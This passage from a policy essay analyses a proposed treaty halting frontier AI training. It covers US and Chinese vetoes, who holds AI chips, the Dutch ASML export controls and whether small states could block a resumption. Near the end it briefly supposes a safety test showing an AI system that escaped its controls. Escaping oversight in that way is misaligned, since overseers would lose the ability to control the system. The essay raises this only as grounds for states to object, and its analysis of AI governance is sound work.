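But Kenya would have no rule to invoke against a decision by Washington and Beijing, whereas African ministers at Cancún could invoke the promise of explicit consensus. Kenya also could not leave without losing its large chip clusters. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties are more likely to include vetoes or exit clauses when their members are very unequal in power, and that one tends to substitute for the other. The MIRI draft gives its ordinary parties no veto and an exit that few would want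 to use. Many states would probably demand better terms, or join only under the economic sanctions that Scher and colleagues have in mind for reluctant states. Telling states honestly that they have no vote is worth less if they were not free to refuse the treaty.

The unfairness is also more serious than in a trade agreement. The draft's preamble warns of "the deaths of all people", and if that is right, a premature training run would endanger Samoans as much as Americans. Yet only the United States and China have a veto, and their companies would probably gain most from resuming. Their rivalry would give everyone else some protection, since China is unlikely to approve a resumption that mainly helps the United States. That protection would disappear if the two agreed to resume together.

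Giving every state a veto would solve this problem, but any one of them could then demand concessions for agreeing to lift the halt, and the great powers would have more reason to leave.

The two-state veto seems more honest than universal consensus but less fair, though much of the unfairness is avoidable. Scher and colleagues' argument about speed is a good reason to let a small council respond to emergencies, but not to let it end a halt that they think might need to last for decades, when a few months of consultation would hardly matter. A treaty could allow the United States and China to lower the limit quickly but require the agreement of both, and of two thirds of all parties, to raise it. With 190 parties, no single small state could block resumption, but 64 of them together could. The United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms.

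## Who could resume or prevent AI training in practice

A vote on resuming training matters only if governments respect it. In the WTO deadlocks of 2026, the side that preferred the default outcome could win by doing nothing, because the Appellate Body stays empty until members agree to fill it. A training halt, by contrast, lasts only while every government with enough chips chooses not to use them for training.

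How much a state's objection matters depends on whether the state can resume AI training alone, deny others what they need to train, and withstand the pressure that follows an objection. The United States is strong in all three. Most other states have some strength in one and little in the other two.

### Who has the chips

Analysts usually measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each matching the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are less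 powerful.

A government needs only a tiny part of that stock to break a halt. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and a long training run might use 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore perform

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days. Such a run uses 0.6% of the world's chips and a hundred times the compute allowed by the limit in the MIRI draft.

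China could manage this too. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the buildings' power capacity, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. It put the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

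On the same assumptions as before, Colossus 2 would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days and Horinger in 36 days. At the bottom of the range, Horinger would need 81 days. These figures assume that each site could devote all its chips to one run, which Horinger may not be able to do because it probably serves many users. A fourteenfold disadvantage matters enormously in a race, but it would delay China by only a few weeks in crossing a fixed limit.

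China also has large sites other than Horinger. Cottier and Bye think two of them probably match or slightly exceed it, and DeepSeek is reportedly planning a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

Part of China's computing capacity depends on foreigners, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds the chips that Chinese companies rent remotely and concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half. The United States could press other governments to cut off the rented chips, but recovering the smuggled ones would be much harder.

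Several smaller states host data centres big enough for such a training run. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia would reach 490,000 H100-equivalents by October, and that Stargate UAE, built for OpenAI, would reach 250,000 by December. At those sizes, the first could complete 10^26 FLOP in six days and the second in 12.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between hosting an activity and being home to the company behind it, and warn that neither by itself gives a government control. Malaysia could stop training at Nusajaya at once by cutting off the electricity, but the site's customers could move their work elsewhere. To resume training against the owners' wishes, Malaysia would have to seize the site and find people to run it. The UAE is in a stronger position because G42, an Emirati company, owns the Stargate site, but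 the country would still depend on the United States for replacement chips.

### Why control of supply is a slow veto

Taiwan has the greatest power to deny other countries new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and factories on the island package nearly all of them. South Korea is a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. Japan supplies wafers, chemicals and production equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

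None of them could switch off chips that are already installed. Worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If supply stopped completely, the world would still have almost as much capacity a year later, though only 30% of what it would otherwise have had. Colossus 2 could still finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

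A cut in chip supply would matter more for much larger training runs. Colossus 2 would need about nine months for a run of 10^28 FLOP, and finishing in one month would take about 10 million H100-equivalents, more than half the stock that Stanford HAI counted. Companies planning runs of that size need new chips, so suppliers could delay them. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, then after two years Colossus 2 could get the same result in about a month without new chips.

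The Dutch veto would take even longer to work, because a chip factory can keep using its lithography machines for years. Refusing to sell new machines mainly limits new factories. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain the machines would probably work faster. Dylan points out in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that ASML's engineers work alongside its machines at customers' factories, and that some repairs depend on skills they can learn only from experience.

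The United States can deny access faster than any of these suppliers. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The US government can also restrict exports of chips, design software and foreign products made with American technology.

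China also has some power to deny others the inputs for AI chips. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one reason for Huawei's low output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

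The table combines these figures with a rougher judgement of how well each state could withstand pressure.

| State | Could it resume alone? | What could it deny others? | Could it withstand pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, within days | Chips, design software, cloud services, finished models | Better than any other state |
| China | Yes, but with smaller runs | Rare earths and some chipmaking materials | Fairly well, though short of advanced chips |
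| Taiwan | Possibly | Almost all new leading chips | Poorly, since it relies on American protection |
| Netherlands | Unlikely soon | New lithography machines and their upkeep | Poorly against the United States |
| Japan | Soon, on American chips | Wafers, materials and equipment | Somewhat, but it relies on American protection |
| South Korea | Possibly, on American chips | High-bandwidth memory | Somewhat, but it relies on American protection |
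| Malaysia, the UAE and other hosts | Only by taking control of a site | Electricity and access at that site | The UAE better than most |
| Samoa | No | Nothing | Very poorly |

Japan's entry is based on a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned, according to Brookings, by the Japanese venture Noetra. If each chip is at least as powerful as one from Nvidia's previous generation, the cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP within 43 days.

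Taiwan shows that a state can have enormous power to deny others AI chips but little freedom to use that power. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026) reports that in June the government was considering tighter rules on AI chip sales to China to match American policy, although leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting the industry.

### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

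The American campaign to restrict ASML's sales to China is the best-documented test of a supplier's leverage. ASML is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. Export controls had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but Chinese factories could still buy DUV machines.

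In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the following month that Washington couldn't simply impose such changes "because the Americans need us too." President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and later that month the two governments reached an unpublished deal. In June the Dutch began to require export licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV models.

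ASML then sold as much as it could. In September the Dutch government gave it licences to keep shipping until January 2024, and it reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked the licences for two of the models.

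In October 2023 the United States claimed the right to license exports of two less advanced ASML models if they contained any American parts and were going to factories that made advanced chips. The Dutch introduced matching controls in September 2024, and the United States stopped applying its rule to those machines. That December it added controls on re-exports from third countries.

The Dutch gave up free trade in one type of machine after another. But they kept about a year of heavy sales after the January deal, the right to issue the licences themselves, and a great deal of business with China, which accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV immersion sales in 2024. Because the Americans had plainly pushed them, they could also tell Beijing that they had little choice.

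Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both countries about whether this amounted to leverage. Some of the evidence suggests it did. The Americans restricted their own companies first, which Alan Estevez, a senior commerce official, called a "down payment" on what they were going to do. They also waited months for the Dutch controls.

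But the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, according to the interviews, and Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to hurt Chinese chipmaking. From the start, American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology and which one former official called a "pistol on the table". They mostly held back because the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several later wished they had pushed harder.

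Former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them, so they may have feared Dutch retaliation without mentioning it. But their silence is consistent with ASML's dependence on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light source for ASML's EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch had cut off American customers, Washington could have stopped ASML from making the machines.

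I would not read the case as proof that the Dutch had no influence.

Washington's patience gave the Dutch time and better terms, but a different president could choose to be less patient. The case also tests only whether the Dutch could withstand pressure to stop selling to China. They never tried to deny anything to the United States, which would have been far riskier.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones and would cover support for DUV machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice over the bill by June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026)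 reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026) described parliament as united behind ASML as a vote in Congress approached.

### Whether middle powers would do better together

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the great power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and could not force it to back down by escalating. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

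A group of countries could meet all three conditions more easily. The United States might pressure the Netherlands alone, but it would be harder to punish the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea at once without damaging its own chip supply. Germany matters because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's EUV machines. Chatham House argues that collective action lowers the risk that a great power will isolate or coerce any one member, much as a coalition at the WTO spreads the consequences of objecting among its members.

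Brookings also wants middle powers to pool their strengths, but opposes using supplies as a weapon because that would invite a confrontation these countries should avoid. It expects even a cautious coalition could face American threats to restrict advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or bring security relationships into the dispute. Japan's Noetra cluster, for example, will run entirely on chips that Washington can restrict.

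Washington is already trying to organise the same countries. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but a middle-power pact to withhold chipmaking supplies would be an obvious target of such a rule.

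Pooling would help most when the group's demand is limited. The group could probably sustain a dispute of several months over safety tests or inspections. It would struggle to sustain an indefinite embargo, because its own companies would lose their best customers and some members might make separate deals.

### Four objections to resuming

Suppose nearly every government has joined a halt to AI training that only a consensus of all parties can lift. A party can still withdraw, and the chips stay in the countries where they are now. No such halt exists, so what follows is inferred from the earlier trade, climate and arms cases and from the figures on chips.

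Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to resume AI training and Samoa objects. If an equal right to object gives states equal influence, the halt should continue until Samoa gets terms it can accept. Steinberg's theory instead predicts that the two powers will press Samoa to drop its objection and will leave the agreement if Samoa refuses.

Steinberg's prediction looks much more likely. The two powers could threaten to cut Samoa's aid or trade. A friendly chair could declare a consensus over Samoa's objection, as Espinosa did with Bolivia. Or the two powers could withdraw and sign a new agreement with a higher limit, as the United States and the EC did with GATT. Withdrawing would be easier than it was in the 1990s, because the United States and the EC still wanted access to the other members' markets, whereas the two powers need nothing from Samoa to train AI. They would therefore concede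 very little for its consent.

Threats might work less well than they do in trade talks, because a government that believed a training run could kill its whole population would have little reason to stay silent for fear of losing aid. But even if Samoa kept objecting, it might be unable to stop the run.

If the Netherlands objected instead, it would have the same formal right as Samoa, so the equal-influence view would predict the same result. Steinberg's view implies that the Dutch would have more influence because of ASML but would still yield. They could refuse to sell new machines and call their engineers home, but American and Chinese companies could begin training on the chips they already had. Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of light sources. The Dutch would also be in a weaker position than in 2023, when China was eager to keep buying from them, because both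 great powers would now oppose them. They might win a few months' delay or stricter safety tests. To slow the later, larger training runs, they would need Germany, Japan and South Korea to join them.

China's objection would be harder to bypass. The United States has enough chips to withdraw and resume training, and China's control of rare earths would not stop the first runs. But China could then resume too, and Horinger alone could pass 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. If Washington feared uncontrolled Chinese training, it would have good reason to maintain the halt and keep negotiating. On the equal-influence view, the objection holds because the rule allows it, while on Steinberg's view it holds only as long as the United States expects to lose more by leaving than by waiting. The two views would imply different outcomes if American officials became confident that China could not catch up, which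 might happen because the United States has 72% of the capacity and China has 10%.

Both views predict that an objection by the United States alone would hold, so this case does little to decide between them. Other governments might be as frustrated as the WTO members that have asked 102 times for new Appellate Body judges. If they left the agreement, the United States could deny most of them chips and cloud services. The exception is China, whose companies could complete smaller runs without American permission, although Horinger would need about a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If China resumed training, an American objection would not be enough to maintain the halt, and the United States would have to choose between resuming as well and using sanctions or force to stop China.

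### What would make a small state's objection hold

A small state would do best to find other objectors before the final meeting, especially states that supply or host chips. Bolivia objected alone and lost, while the African and ACP ministers at Cancún held out because there were too many of them to isolate. Binding trade agreements and promises of replacement aid would also make it safer for poorer governments to join the objectors.

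The reason for an objection also matters. If a published test showed that a system had escaped its controls, voters and officials in the United States and China would worry as much as those in Samoa. The great powers could dismiss a demand for money as blackmail, but they would find it harder to justify ignoring a failed safety test. A request to repeat the test in three months would also delay training far less than a demand to extend the halt indefinitely, so the great powers would have less reason to leave the agreement.

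The treaty could make leaving less useful by taking away a departing party's large chip clusters, as the MIRI draft does. That government would then need new chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could delay it by refusing to supply them.

Such a rule would have to be extremely strict. If the parties disabled 99% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted, the remaining 171,000 could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days if one government gathered them. If they disabled 99.9%, the run would take 171 days, which might give the other parties time to respond.
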